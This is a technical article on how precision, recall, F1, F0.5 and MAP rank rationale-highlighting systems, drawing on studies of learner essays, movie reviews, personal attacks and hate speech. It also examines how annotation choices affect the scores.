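Weighted Soft Attention squares the scores before averaging, so that the strongest tokens stand out. Two extra training terms pull the lowest score in the document toward 0 and the highest toward the document's label, which is 1 for a beginner and 0 for an advanced learner. This had worked for single sentences, but in a long document those terms act on only two tokens at a time, and Bujel and colleagues found that on average only 5% of tokens received a training signal. Most scores ended up close to 1, and the researchers suspect that these scores stayed near their starting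 values.

Learning to classify the documents does little to correct this. Each token's weight is its squared score divided by the sum of all the squared scores, so if every score dropped from 0.99 to 0.33, the weights and the predicted label would stay the same. The classifier can therefore be accurate even when its scores are useless as highlights. In the dataset that keeps only positive marks, one negative movie review contains the sentence "it is one of the most ludicrously conceived efforts in recent history". Nobody had marked any of it, but nearly every word scored 0.99 and the lowest score was 0.70.

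Ranked Soft Attention trains every token's score, pushing a fixed percentage of the scores, the highest ones, toward the document's label and the rest toward 0. This system and Weighted Soft Attention both use Longformer, a language model built for long texts. Compositional Soft Attention uses the Ranked training method but processes one sentence at a time with RoBERTa, then combines the tokens from all the sentences.

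Bujel and colleagues compared these systems with two baselines. The self-attention baseline ranks tokens by the attention they receive from a special start token in Longformer's last layer, and highlights the top 10% or so. The random baseline scores tokens at random and highlights about the same number.

### One set of highlights, five metrics

These are the results for BEA 2019:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | MAP |
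|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Soft Attention | 0.121 | 0.884 | 0.212 | 0.146 | 0.164 |
| Self-attention baseline | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.150 | 0.138 |
| Ranked Soft Attention | 0.201 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.186 |
| Compositional Soft Attention | 0.201 | 0.210 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
| Random | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.167 |

And these are the results for FCE:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | MAP |
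|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Soft Attention | 0.148 | 0.834 | 0.248 | 0.176 | 0.162 |
| Self-attention baseline | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| Ranked Soft Attention | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.222 | 0.234 | 0.188 |
| Compositional Soft Attention | 0.252 | 0.188 | 0.211 | 0.232 | 0.197 |
| Random | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.159 |

On BEA, Weighted Soft Attention finds 88% of the evidence tokens, but only 12% of the tokens it highlights are evidence. It highlights about seven times as many tokens as the annotators did. It still has the highest F1, but it ranks fourth out of five on F0.5 and last on precision, and its MAP is slightly below the random score. Bujel and colleagues attribute the high F1 to the scores near 1.

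The next table ranks the five systems under each metric, with the BEA rank first and the FCE rank second.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Soft Attention | 5 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Self-attention baseline | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 5 |
| Ranked Soft Attention | 1 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Compositional Soft Attention | 2 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
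| Random | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 4 |

F1 ranks the systems in the same order as recall on both datasets. F1, which sets beta to 1, puts Weighted Soft Attention first, but a slightly stronger preference for precision would put another system first. Based on the published precision and recall, Weighted Soft Attention leads only if beta is above about 0.95 on BEA and about 0.88 on FCE.

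F0.5 exposes over-highlighting less well on FCE than on the other dataset. On FCE, Weighted Soft Attention ranks third, ahead of the self-attention baseline, even though the baseline's highlights are more precise. The baseline finds only 12% of the evidence, which lowers its F0.5 more than over-highlighting lowers the score of Weighted Soft Attention. Beta would have to fall below about 0.33 to reverse their order. The precision and recall columns make it obvious that Weighted Soft Attention marks most of the text, but someone who saw only the F0.5 column might take it for a mediocre highlighter.

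The self-attention baseline ranks third on precision but last on MAP, below even the random scores. This is possible because MAP also depends on the order of the highlighted tokens and on the tokens ranked below the cut-off.

### Marking every token would have won on F1

None of the tables includes the highlight-everything baseline, but the precision in the random row gives an estimate of the evidence rate, about 12.5% on BEA and 15.0% on FCE. The estimates below use those rates and the random rows for the movie reviews.

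| | Estimated evidence rate | Every token, F1 | Best system, F1 | Every token, F0.5 | Best system, F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEA 2019 | 12.5% | 0.222 | 0.212 | 0.151 | 0.202 |
| FCE | 15.0% | 0.261 | 0.248 | 0.181 | 0.234 |
| Positive reviews | 3.7% | 0.072 | 0.255 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Negative reviews | 4.2% | 0.081 | 0.273 | 0.052 | 0.227 |

On both sets of essays, marking every token would have beaten all the trained systems on F1. Weighted Soft Attention comes closest because it highlighted most of the tokens, about 91% in BEA and 84% in FCE at these evidence rates. On F0.5, it scores just below the mark-everything baseline, while Ranked and Compositional Soft Attention score well above it. Judged by F1, then, none of the systems appears to have learned anything useful about where the errors are, but judged by F0.5, two of them do. The MAP results support the F0.5 result, since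 those two are the only systems that beat random scores on both datasets, though only slightly.

Bujel and colleagues report evidence rates of 9% for BEA and 13% for FCE, measured on the development documents. Those rates would put the F1 baselines at 0.165 and 0.230, and Weighted Soft Attention would appear to beat both. The random row is a better guide because it comes from the same evaluation as the other results. Bujel's 2022 thesis, which describes an earlier stage of the work, reports random results with a precision of 0.121 on BEA and 0.147 on FCE. These would give baselines of 0.215 and 0.256, still above Weighted Soft Attention, though by only 0.003 on BEA. That margin is too small to show that marking everything is better, but an F1 of 0.212 is unimpressive when marking everything scores about the same.

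Part of the difficulty is that the labels do not match the marks well, because advanced learners make mistakes too. In the FCE development documents, annotators marked 17% of the tokens in the weaker candidates' essays and 9% in the stronger candidates'. Ranked training pulls every score in the stronger essays toward 0, so a model that learned this perfectly would highlight nothing there. If the two groups wrote about the same amount, it would miss around a third of the evidence tokens.

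### Movie reviews

On the movie reviews, the ranking depends much less on the metric. Compositional Soft Attention ranks first on both versions of the dataset by every token metric except recall.

| | Positive, F1 | Positive, F0.5 | Positive, MAP | Negative, F1 | Negative, F0.5 | Negative, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Soft Attention | 0.069 | 0.044 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.106 |
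| Self-attention baseline | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| Ranked Soft Attention | 0.141 | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.196 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| Compositional Soft Attention | 0.255 | 0.201 | 0.268 | 0.273 | 0.227 | 0.298 |
| Random | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.099 |

Weighted Soft Attention over-highlights here too, with a recall above 0.92 on both versions. But evidence is so rare that marking almost everything gives an F1 of only 0.07 or 0.08, less than a third of Compositional Soft Attention's. On the essays, the same behavior was enough to rank it first because evidence was more common and the competing systems were weak.

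The estimated evidence rates of about 4% are half the 8% that Bujel and colleagues list for the reviews. Their figure probably covers only the reviews that have marks. In each version of the dataset, half of the reviews have no marks, so any token a system highlights in them is a false positive. At a rate of 8%, the baseline of marking every token would score 0.148 and appear to beat Ranked Soft Attention on the positive reviews.

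MAP seems to leave out the unmarked reviews, as is usual. Random scores have a MAP of 0.085 on the positive reviews, which is about right for texts of this length if the evidence rate is 7% or 8%, but far too high if it is 4%. Compositional Soft Attention ranks first on MAP and also on F1 and F0.5, which count the unmarked reviews, so its lead doesn't depend on whether they are included.

Its highlights are still too long. It marks about two and a half times as many tokens as the annotators did on the positive version and twice as many on the negative one. In one sentence praising a Jet Li film, it gave 32 of the 33 tokens a score above 0.5. Bujel and colleagues point out that the evidence tokens still scored higher than the others, so the ranking was good but the threshold was too low.

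Compositional Soft Attention was also the least accurate classifier of the four trained systems on every dataset. On FCE, its F1 for the document labels was 0.813, compared with about 0.89 for the others. Someone choosing a system by how well it classifies documents would have rejected the one that ranked evidence best.

### How firm are the rankings?

The F1 leads on the essays are small compared with the differences between training runs. On BEA, Weighted Soft Attention leads Compositional Soft Attention, which has a reported spread of 0.017, by 0.008. On FCE, Weighted Soft Attention leads Ranked Soft Attention by 0.026, and the spreads for the two systems are 0.014 and 0.024. A different system could easily come first in another three runs.

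The F0.5 results are more convincing evidence against Weighted Soft Attention, which trails both newer methods by 0.05 to 0.06 on each set of essays. Bujel and colleagues do not give the spread for F0.5, so it is hard to say exactly how strong this evidence is. Ranked and Compositional Soft Attention differ by only 0.006 and 0.002, and each scores higher on one dataset, so neither has a meaningful lead.

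The thesis shows how much training choices can change F1. In it, Weighted Soft Attention came fourth of six on both sets of essays. Its recall was as high as before, but the competing systems highlighted more than they did in 2023, and their F1 scores were higher.

One reason is probably the way the thesis set k, the percentage of tokens that Ranked training pulls toward the document's label. (The thesis calls the method Top-k Rest-0.) Bujel tried values from 10% to 60% and compared the token F1 on development documents, with one run for each value:

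| k | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCE | 0.104 | 0.163 | 0.192 | 0.247 | 0.214 | 0.235 |
| BEA 2019 | 0.151 | 0.229 | 0.197 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.265 |
| Positive reviews | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Negative reviews | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.146 |

A k of 10% is closest to the true evidence rates, but it gave the lowest F1 on three of the four datasets. Bujel chose 50%, partly because its F1 was stable and partly because splitting the tokens in half seemed intuitive. People marked about a tenth of the text as evidence, so training a model to treat half of it as evidence is an odd choice unless the metric favors long highlights.

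For the 2023 paper, Bujel and colleagues instead set k from the share of evidence in documents of the positive class. On FCE, the Ranked method's recall falls from 0.423 in the thesis to 0.213 in the paper, and its F1 falls from 0.278 to 0.222. Its F0.5 hardly changes, from 0.232 (calculated from the thesis's precision and recall) to 0.234. The newer version is therefore clearly worse by F1 but just as good by F0.5.

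This comparison is rough because the training formula also changed, and because it is unclear which documents some of the F1 scores come from. The thesis prints the same scores for several systems in a table labelled as development results and in others labelled as test results.

### Rescoring the 2021 sentence classifiers

Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) introduced Weighted Soft Attention in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*. They trained RoBERTa to classify whether a sentence contained a grammatical error, then tested whether the model could also identify the incorrect words. The data again came from FCE and BEA 2019, but as separate sentences instead of whole essays, and the results were averaged over five runs.

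They compared the method with LIME, with plain soft attention, which does not square the scores, and with RoBERTa's own attention heads. A head is one of many parallel units that set how much each token draws on the others, and a word's score is the average attention it receives from the rest of the sentence.

In 2021, Bujel and colleagues reported F1 and MAP as their main token metrics, with precision and recall in an appendix. The F0.5 values below are calculated from the precision and recall in that appendix.

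| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FCE** | | | | | |
| Weighted soft attention | 0.208 | 0.854 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.539 |
| Soft attention | 0.198 | 0.854 | 0.322 | 0.234 | 0.489 |
| Attention heads | 0.267 | 0.224 | 0.243 | 0.257 | 0.480 |
| Random | 0.151 | 0.498 | 0.232 | 0.176 | 0.340 |
| **BEA 2019** | | | | | |
| Weighted soft attention | 0.142 | 0.855 | 0.244 | 0.170 | 0.411 |
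| Soft attention | 0.132 | 0.872 | 0.229 | 0.159 | 0.358 |
| Attention heads | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.197 | 0.189 | 0.406 |
| LIME | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.314 |
| Random | 0.101 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.120 | 0.270 |

Weighted soft attention scores higher than the attention heads on F1, by a wide margin on FCE and a smaller one on BEA, but the heads score higher on F0.5 on both datasets. The order changes at a beta of about 0.57 on FCE and 0.68 on BEA, so a beta of 0.5 is only just low enough to favour the heads on FCE.

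In this experiment, MAP agrees with F1, not with F0.5. Weighted soft attention ranks the words best on both datasets, although its lead over the heads on BEA is tiny. Its weakness is the threshold of 0.5, at which it marks four times as many words as the annotators on FCE and six times as many on BEA. A higher threshold would probably improve its F0.5. On whole essays, however, the same method ranked the words poorly, with a MAP close to random.

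Its F1 on sentences is also higher than the F1 from marking everything, which is about 0.263 on FCE and 0.183 on BEA, again using the random row's precision. On FCE, the attention heads' F1 of 0.243 is below that baseline, but their F0.5 of 0.257 is far above the 0.182 from marking everything.

The heads also benefited from marked words, which Bujel and colleagues used to choose the head with the best token-level MAP on development data and to set the threshold that maximized its token F1 there. Weighted soft attention used its built-in threshold of 0.5, so it could work on a dataset without marked words. It lost on F0.5 partly because its threshold was not tuned on such words. The heads' threshold was chosen for F1, though, and one chosen for F0.5 might have increased their lead.

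F0.5 also changes the comparison with earlier work. Bujel and colleagues presented weighted soft attention as a new state of the art, ahead of Rei and Søgaard's 2018 LSTM-based soft attention network. On FCE, the 2018 network had a precision of 0.280, a recall of 0.299, an F1 of 0.283 and an F0.5 of 0.284. Weighted soft attention clearly improved the ranking of the words and raised F1 to 0.333, but its highlights were less precise and its F0.5 was only 0.245.

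Rei and Søgaard considered F0.5 and noted that researchers usually score error detection with it because of what users want. They chose F1 because they were interested in how accurately the network labelled words. F1 is a reasonable choice for studying a network, but their own account of F0.5 suggests that it would have been the better metric for choosing a tool to show to language learners.

The ranking does not always change with the metric. On the uncertainty task that Rei and Søgaard had also used, weighted soft attention had an F1 of 0.673, compared with 0.571 for LIME. Weighted soft attention also leads on calculated F0.5, but by a much smaller margin, 0.620 to 0.607.

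### LIME's threshold on BEA

LIME's F1 of 0.021 on BEA is the lowest in the table, far below the random baseline's 0.167. Bujel and colleagues mention it in their introduction as a sign that LIME has difficulty finding the right words. Its MAP of 0.314, however, is somewhat above the random score of 0.270. LIME ranked the words a little better than chance, but the threshold then discarded nearly all of them.

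LIME's recall was 0.011, and it highlighted only about one word for every twelve that the annotators had marked. The few words it highlighted were evidence more often than randomly chosen words, with a precision of 0.135 compared with 0.101. Lowering the threshold until LIME marked every word would have raised its F1 to about 0.183, nearly nine times its actual score, without improving the explanation.

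Bujel and colleagues had tuned the threshold on development data, where 0.010 gave the best F1 for BEA. The best value for FCE was 0.001, and LIME reached an F1 of 0.246 on that dataset. LIME's scores for these tasks can be extremely small. In one FCE sentence with several errors, every word's LIME score rounds to 0.00, so a threshold of 0.010 would highlight nothing. The paper does not explain why the BEA threshold failed on the test sentences.

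F0.5 doesn't help in this case. At 0.042 it is almost as low as F1, because both are computed from the same nearly empty highlight. LIME's MAP doesn't show that it was good at the task either, since the attention heads had a MAP of 0.406 on the same sentences and needed far less computation.

### Newer models, the same arithmetic

RoBERTa and Longformer are old models, and these scores don't show what current systems can do. In 2025, Brinner and Zarrieß reached an F1 of 0.544 on the movie reviews at matched length, also without training on marked words. That is about twice the best F1 in the 2023 study, but the two figures are not comparable because Brinner and Zarrieß used ERASER's exhaustive marks. According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), those marks cover 31.4% of the words on average. At that rate, marking every word would give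 an F1 of about 0.48, well above the 0.32 implied by the 50 thoroughly marked validation reviews.

The same kind of reversal still occurs with large language models that correct learners' essays. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven such models on BEA 2019, with F0.5 as the main metric. The scores count edits, so they can't be compared with scores for rationales. When simply asked to fix the errors, the models had high recall but poor precision, because they also rewrote phrases that were already correct.

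That simple request gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, a precision of 0.453 and a recall of 0.469 on the development essays. When Karpo and Chernodub told the model to make only minimal edits, precision rose to 0.564 and recall fell to 0.276. The stricter instruction scored slightly higher on F0.5 (0.467 versus 0.456) but lower on F1, calculated from the same precision and recall (0.370 versus 0.461).

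## When missed evidence costs more, and when the human marks are incomplete

The usual argument for F0.5 is that a language learner may prefer a tool that misses some errors to one that flags correct phrases. A content moderator may prefer the opposite, because overlooking a threat that the model left unmarked can lead to the wrong decision, while a few extra highlighted words take only a little time to read. F0.5 can also be misleading when annotators marked only part of the evidence.

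### Finding every personal attack

Extract-then-predict models usually learn to select just enough text to support the label. If a comment contains three insults, one may be enough. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) argue that this is the wrong aim for moderating online comments. A moderator who sees one highlighted insult gets only part of the evidence, and the person who wrote the comment might conclude that the other two were acceptable. In their data, 29% of the comments with any personal attack had more than one.

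They trained their model on roughly 100,000 Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks. To test its highlights, they had 40 undergraduates mark the attacks in 1,089 comments, with about four students per comment, and took the majority vote for each token.

They made two changes to an existing extract-then-predict model. First, they changed the predictor's default output for when the extractor selects nothing. This is normally about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means an attack, but they set it to 0.05 because a comment with nothing to highlight probably contains no attack.

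The other change was a second predictor that receives only the text the extractor left out and can detect any insult still there. Training penalizes the extractor whenever this predictor's output differs from what it would be with no text, so the extractor learns to leave no insults behind. The gaps in the text are also a clue, because a comment with many words removed probably contained an attack. Carton, Mei and Resnick therefore trained the second predictor with half of the masks swapped between comments with high and low attack scores.

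The table compares the highlights with the students' marks. F2 and F0.5 are calculated from the published precision and recall. F2 sets beta to 2, which favors recall.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Original model | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| With the new default | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
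| With both changes | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Individual students | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The new default mainly raised precision. The second predictor then raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58 without lowering precision, so the gain did not come simply from marking more text at random.

Carton, Mei and Resnick write that their best model approaches average human performance on F1. It is just as close on F2, but the students are well ahead on F0.5 because the model, while finding as much of the marked text as a student does, also highlights more text that the other students did not mark. The F1 comparison makes the model look slightly closer to the students than it is. The students' F1 is an average of many separate scores, and applying the formula to their average precision and recall instead gives 0.59.

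F0.5 also ranks logistic regression above LIME, although logistic regression finds only 12% of the marked tokens. It highlights words like "jerk" and little else. This may be less of a problem for a moderator who reads the words around each highlight, because they need only part of each attack to be highlighted. Logistic regression highlights at least part of 70% of the separate attacks, compared with 87% for the model with both changes.

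The original model already had a recall of 0.52, which is surprising for a model trained to select as little as possible. To find out why, the researchers took multi-phrase highlights from the version with the new default and removed one phrase at a time. In 65% of cases, removal improved the model's score on its own training objective, so the phrase was unnecessary. In the other 35%, removal lowered the score so much that the average effect was negative. Selecting extra phrases reduces the risk of missing a necessary one, since the model cannot identify in advance which phrases are necessary.

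The argument for high recall here is about what moderators need, but Carton, Mei and Resnick did not test it with moderators. They say that only experiments with people can show whether complete, human-like highlights are best for this work.

### When annotators stop early

A sufficient rationale contains enough evidence to justify the label, and a comprehensive one contains all the evidence for it. These terms describe what the annotators marked, and are separate from the faithfulness metrics called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If an annotator stops after marking the first few persuasive phrases in a review, the rationale is sufficient, but a model's correct highlights elsewhere in the review will count as false positives.

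Suppose a review has 10 tokens of real evidence and the annotator marked 5 of them. A thorough model highlights all 10, while a brief model highlights only the 5 marked tokens.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scored against the 5 marked tokens** | | | | |
| Thorough model | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Brief model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Scored against all 10** | | | | |
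| Thorough model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brief model | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The thorough model made no mistakes, but half of its highlights count as errors, which lowers its F0.5 more than its F1. Incomplete marks also lower average precision. If a model ranks the 10 real evidence tokens above everything else, in random order, its expected AP against the 5 tokens humans marked is 0.61, not 1.

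The effect on a ranking of models can be worked out if the marks are a random sample of the evidence. Let c be the share of the evidence that annotators marked. On average, the number of true positives and the number of evidence tokens both shrink by the factor c, while the number of highlighted tokens stays the same. Measured recall is then about right, but measured precision is only c times the true precision. In the count form, the score becomes:

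F-beta = c(1 + beta²)TP / (c × beta² × evidence tokens + highlighted tokens)

where TP and the evidence tokens are the complete counts. Apart from a constant factor, this is the score that complete marks would give with a smaller beta, namely beta × √c. If annotators marked half of the evidence, F1 ranks models as a beta of 0.71 would with complete marks, and F0.5 ranks them as a beta of 0.35 would. Incomplete marks therefore push every F-score toward precision, and choosing F0.5 pushes it further. To get the ranking that F1 would give with complete marks, a researcher would need a beta of 1.41.

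Real marks aren't a random sample of the evidence. Annotators probably mark the most obvious phrases first, which helps a model that highlights only a few phrases and picks the same ones.

In ERASER's movie reviews, the original marks cover only 39% as much of the validation text as the exhaustive marks do, so c is about 0.39, although the two kinds of marks come from different sets of reviews. A model that reproduced the exhaustive marks perfectly would have a precision of about 0.39, an F1 of 0.56 and an F0.5 of 0.44 against the original marks. F1 on the original marks would rank models roughly as an F-score with a beta of 0.62 would on the exhaustive marks.

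The exhaustive annotators marked more and longer phrases in the reviews. Calculated from DeYoung and colleagues' counts, they marked about 12 phrases per review, averaging 12.8 tokens each, compared with about 8 phrases averaging 6.6 tokens in the original marks. In the medical trial reports, the number of marked passages rose from about 1.3 to 5 per question, but the passages did not get longer.

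DeYoung and colleagues collected these marks so that recall would measure how much of all the evidence a model finds. They covered three datasets:

- **Movie reviews:** two hired annotators marked each of the 200 test reviews, taking about five minutes per review.
- **Medical trial reports:** four medical professionals marked 125 documents between them, with one person per document. Each document took about 31 minutes and cost $13.
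- **BoolQ:** three crowd workers marked each of 199 test documents, taking about 21 minutes per document.

They considered the marks in the other four datasets, including FEVER, more or less comprehensive already. Carton and colleagues disagree about FEVER in their 2020 study of human rationales. They do not expect its marks to be comprehensive, because each is a single continuous passage that may not cover all the relevant information. They do expect the marks in MultiRC and e-SNLI to be comprehensive.

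Annotators still disagree when asked to mark all the evidence. On the movie reviews, only 69% of the tokens that an individual hired annotator marked were also in the majority vote.

Unmarked evidence may also explain some low scores on hotel reviews. In *You Only Forward Once*, Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023) trained a version of BERT that drops unimportant tokens as it processes a text and treats the remaining ones as the rationale. It classified 98% to 100% of hotel reviews correctly, but its token F1 was only 0.52 to 0.58. On beer reviews, the same method scored 0.79 to 0.91.

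Jiang and colleagues blame inconsistent annotation for the low scores. In one hotel review, the annotators marked "good location" as the evidence about location. The model also highlighted a phrase about being close to Potsdam, which supports the same label but counts as a false positive. In a review about cleanliness, the annotators marked the concluding sentences, while the model also picked out specific details. Their examples are convincing, but they give only three, and the model also made real errors, such as highlighting only part of a relevant sentence. They would need to count the disputed highlights to show how much the annotation lowered the scores.

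### How much people mark depends on the interface

In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) tested whether different instructions change what people mark. They recruited 332 participants online and had each label the same ten movie reviews as positive or negative, then select the words that supported the label. Groups saw different instructions or interfaces, and the analysis used 18 people from each.

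The instructions made little difference. One group had to select "ALL" the words and phrases that suggested the label, while others had to select the most important ones. Across the six sets of instructions, the median participant selected between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, and the differences were not statistically significant. Asking for all the evidence may therefore not be enough to produce comprehensive marks. The annotators hired for ERASER did mark much more than the original ones, but DeYoung and colleagues also checked the new marks against in-house annotations.

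Individuals differed much more than the groups did. Among people who got Zaidan and colleagues' instructions, a quarter selected less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter selected more than 18.2%.

The interface also had a large effect. The median was 14.2% when participants could drag the cursor across several words at once. It fell to 5.7% when they had to click on each word, and to 4.5% when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". On the same reviews, F1 for a model that highlights everything would therefore fall from 0.25 to 0.09.

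Three groups of 18 people highlighted evidence in a review that called a film the "worst movie I have seen". Everyone selected "worst", but nine people selected the whole phrase when they could drag to highlight, three when they could not, and one when the task asked only for words. If a model highlights only "worst" and the annotator marked all five words, its F1 is 0.33 and its F0.5 is 0.56. If the model highlights all five words and the annotator marked only "worst", its F1 is still 0.33 but its F0.5 falls to 0.24. F0.5 therefore penalizes extra context much more than missing context, even though the difference between the model's highlights and the annotator's may come from a design choice in the annotation tool.

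Participants almost always agreed on whether a review was positive, but much less on the evidence. Sullivan and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was at least 0.8 for the labels on every review but only about 0.3 for the rationales. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that treating such marks as the truth when scoring a model is questionable.

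More annotators would help somewhat. The researchers counted how many people selected each word under one set of instructions and correlated those counts with the counts from another set. The correlation was about 0.6 with three people per set and above 0.9 with 18. The results from the usual two or three annotators therefore depend a lot on chance. Ten reviews chosen for their variety can't show how large these effects are in other tasks.

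### Majority votes and graded marks for hate speech

In hate speech detection, people may disagree about the label as well as the evidence. Muscato and colleagues used two datasets with different levels of annotator agreement. HateXplain has about 20,000 English posts, each marked by three annotators, with an alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales. HateBRXplain has about 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians, each marked by two experts, with an alpha of 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales.

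A majority vote removes words that only one of three annotators marked. Two annotators labeled a post about immigration hate speech and marked six and five words in it. The third labeled it offensive and marked eight, including "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", which nobody else had marked. The majority vote keeps six words, while the union of all three annotators' marks has nine. One model highlighted exactly those six words, and another highlighted exactly those nine.

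| | Six-word model, F1 | Six-word model, F0.5 | Nine-word model, F1 | Nine-word model, F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the majority vote | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Against the union | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each model gets a perfect score under one standard. Scoring each model against each annotator separately and averaging gives an F1 of 0.87 for the six-word model and 0.82 for the nine-word model. This is fairer because each model's highlight matches some of the annotators' judgments.

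Muscato and colleagues also tested whether models learn better highlights from marks that preserve disagreement. They trained BERT models on majority votes, on unions, and on graded marks, which give a word that two of three annotators chose a weight of about 0.67. The next table shows the results for a method that trains a model's attention to match the human marks. The two graded versions use different formulas for the training error, and both also use graded labels.

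| Training marks | English, token F1 | English, AUPRC | Portuguese, token F1 | Portuguese, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Graded, soft loss | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that the softer versions generally score better on both kinds of metric. For this method, that is true only on the English posts and only with one of the two error formulas. The majority vote did best on the Portuguese comments. Changing the formula altered token F1 by at least 0.2, far more than the gain from graded marks on the English posts. The study used a single random seed, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

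The annotators' average overlap with one another, measured as intersection over union, was 0.35 on the English posts and 0.67 on the Portuguese ones, which corresponds to an F1 of roughly 0.52 and 0.80. A token F1 of 0.65 on the English posts is therefore higher than one annotator would typically get against another. But the majority vote is easier to match than one person's marks because it leaves out most of the individual choices, so the higher score doesn't mean the model is better than a person at finding evidence.

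People also disagree when they are asked to rate highlights. In a small study, five people rated highlights for 40 English posts on a scale from 1 to 5. For one sexist post, two people gave the highlight a 4 for plausibility, and the other three gave it a 3, a 2 and a 1.

### Allowing for different boundaries

A metric can allow for annotators who agree on where the evidence is but not on where it begins and ends. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) proposes one such metric, Span Coverage F1, which was designed for hallucinations, not rationales. The paper tests it on the English answers from Mu-SHROOM, each marked by several annotators. In 22.3% of cases where two annotators marked different text in the same answer, one annotator's marks lay entirely inside the other's, and both had marked the same number of separate passages.

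The metric counts whole spans, meaning unbroken stretches of text:

Precision = predicted spans that lie inside a marked span / all predicted spans

Recall = marked spans that contain a predicted span / all marked spans

Span Coverage F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. If an annotator marked "worst movie I have seen" and the model highlights only "worst", the model gets a perfect score. If the annotator marked only "worst" and the model highlights the whole phrase, the score is 0.

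Belikova and Rykov tested Span Coverage F1 by treating one annotator's marks as the prediction and combining the other annotators' marks into the reference. When they changed the reference from a majority vote to the broader union, Span Coverage F1 for the same marks rose from 0.410 to 0.750, while ordinary character-level F1 fell from 0.653 to 0.568.

The new metric gives no credit for highlighting a whole document, unless the annotator marked the whole document too. But predicting a single character inside each marked span gives a perfect score of 1, even though those characters make up only 3.1% of the marked text on average. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting the metric alongside a measure of overlap. The metric also gives no credit for correctly highlighting evidence that the annotators failed to mark, because those highlights lie outside every marked span.

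### What readers gain from highlights

The best basis for choosing beta would be how highlights affect the people who read them. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a study involved older adults or whether a product review was about a book. Some workers saw plain text, and the others saw highlights of varying quality, with a note that these might help. The project's data contain 27,711 judgments from 1,851 workers (Ramirez Medina, Baez and colleagues, 2019, *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting*).

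The highlights came mostly from other workers. Two researchers separated the useful ones, which could help someone answer correctly, from those that gave no information or could lead to a wrong answer. They then created conditions in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights. Another condition combined all the highlights for each document and emphasized words more strongly when more people had chosen them.

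Highlighting reduced the effort of classifying the texts but did not improve accuracy, and poor highlights could lower it. Ramírez and colleagues also cite an earlier study of privacy policies in which automatically highlighting relevant paragraphs saved annotators time without changing their accuracy.

For this kind of task, the results weakly support favoring precision, with a beta below 1. Workers could still read the rest of the text, so evidence missing from a highlight probably slowed them down more than it reduced their accuracy, while a misleading highlight could cause a wrong answer. The support is weak because the researchers varied how many documents had useful highlights, not the share of correct or missing words within each one. They also grouped misleading highlights with merely uninformative ones. One good passage is enough for a worker to tell that a review is about a book,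 so the result may not apply to tasks such as moderation, where a person may need to see every insult.

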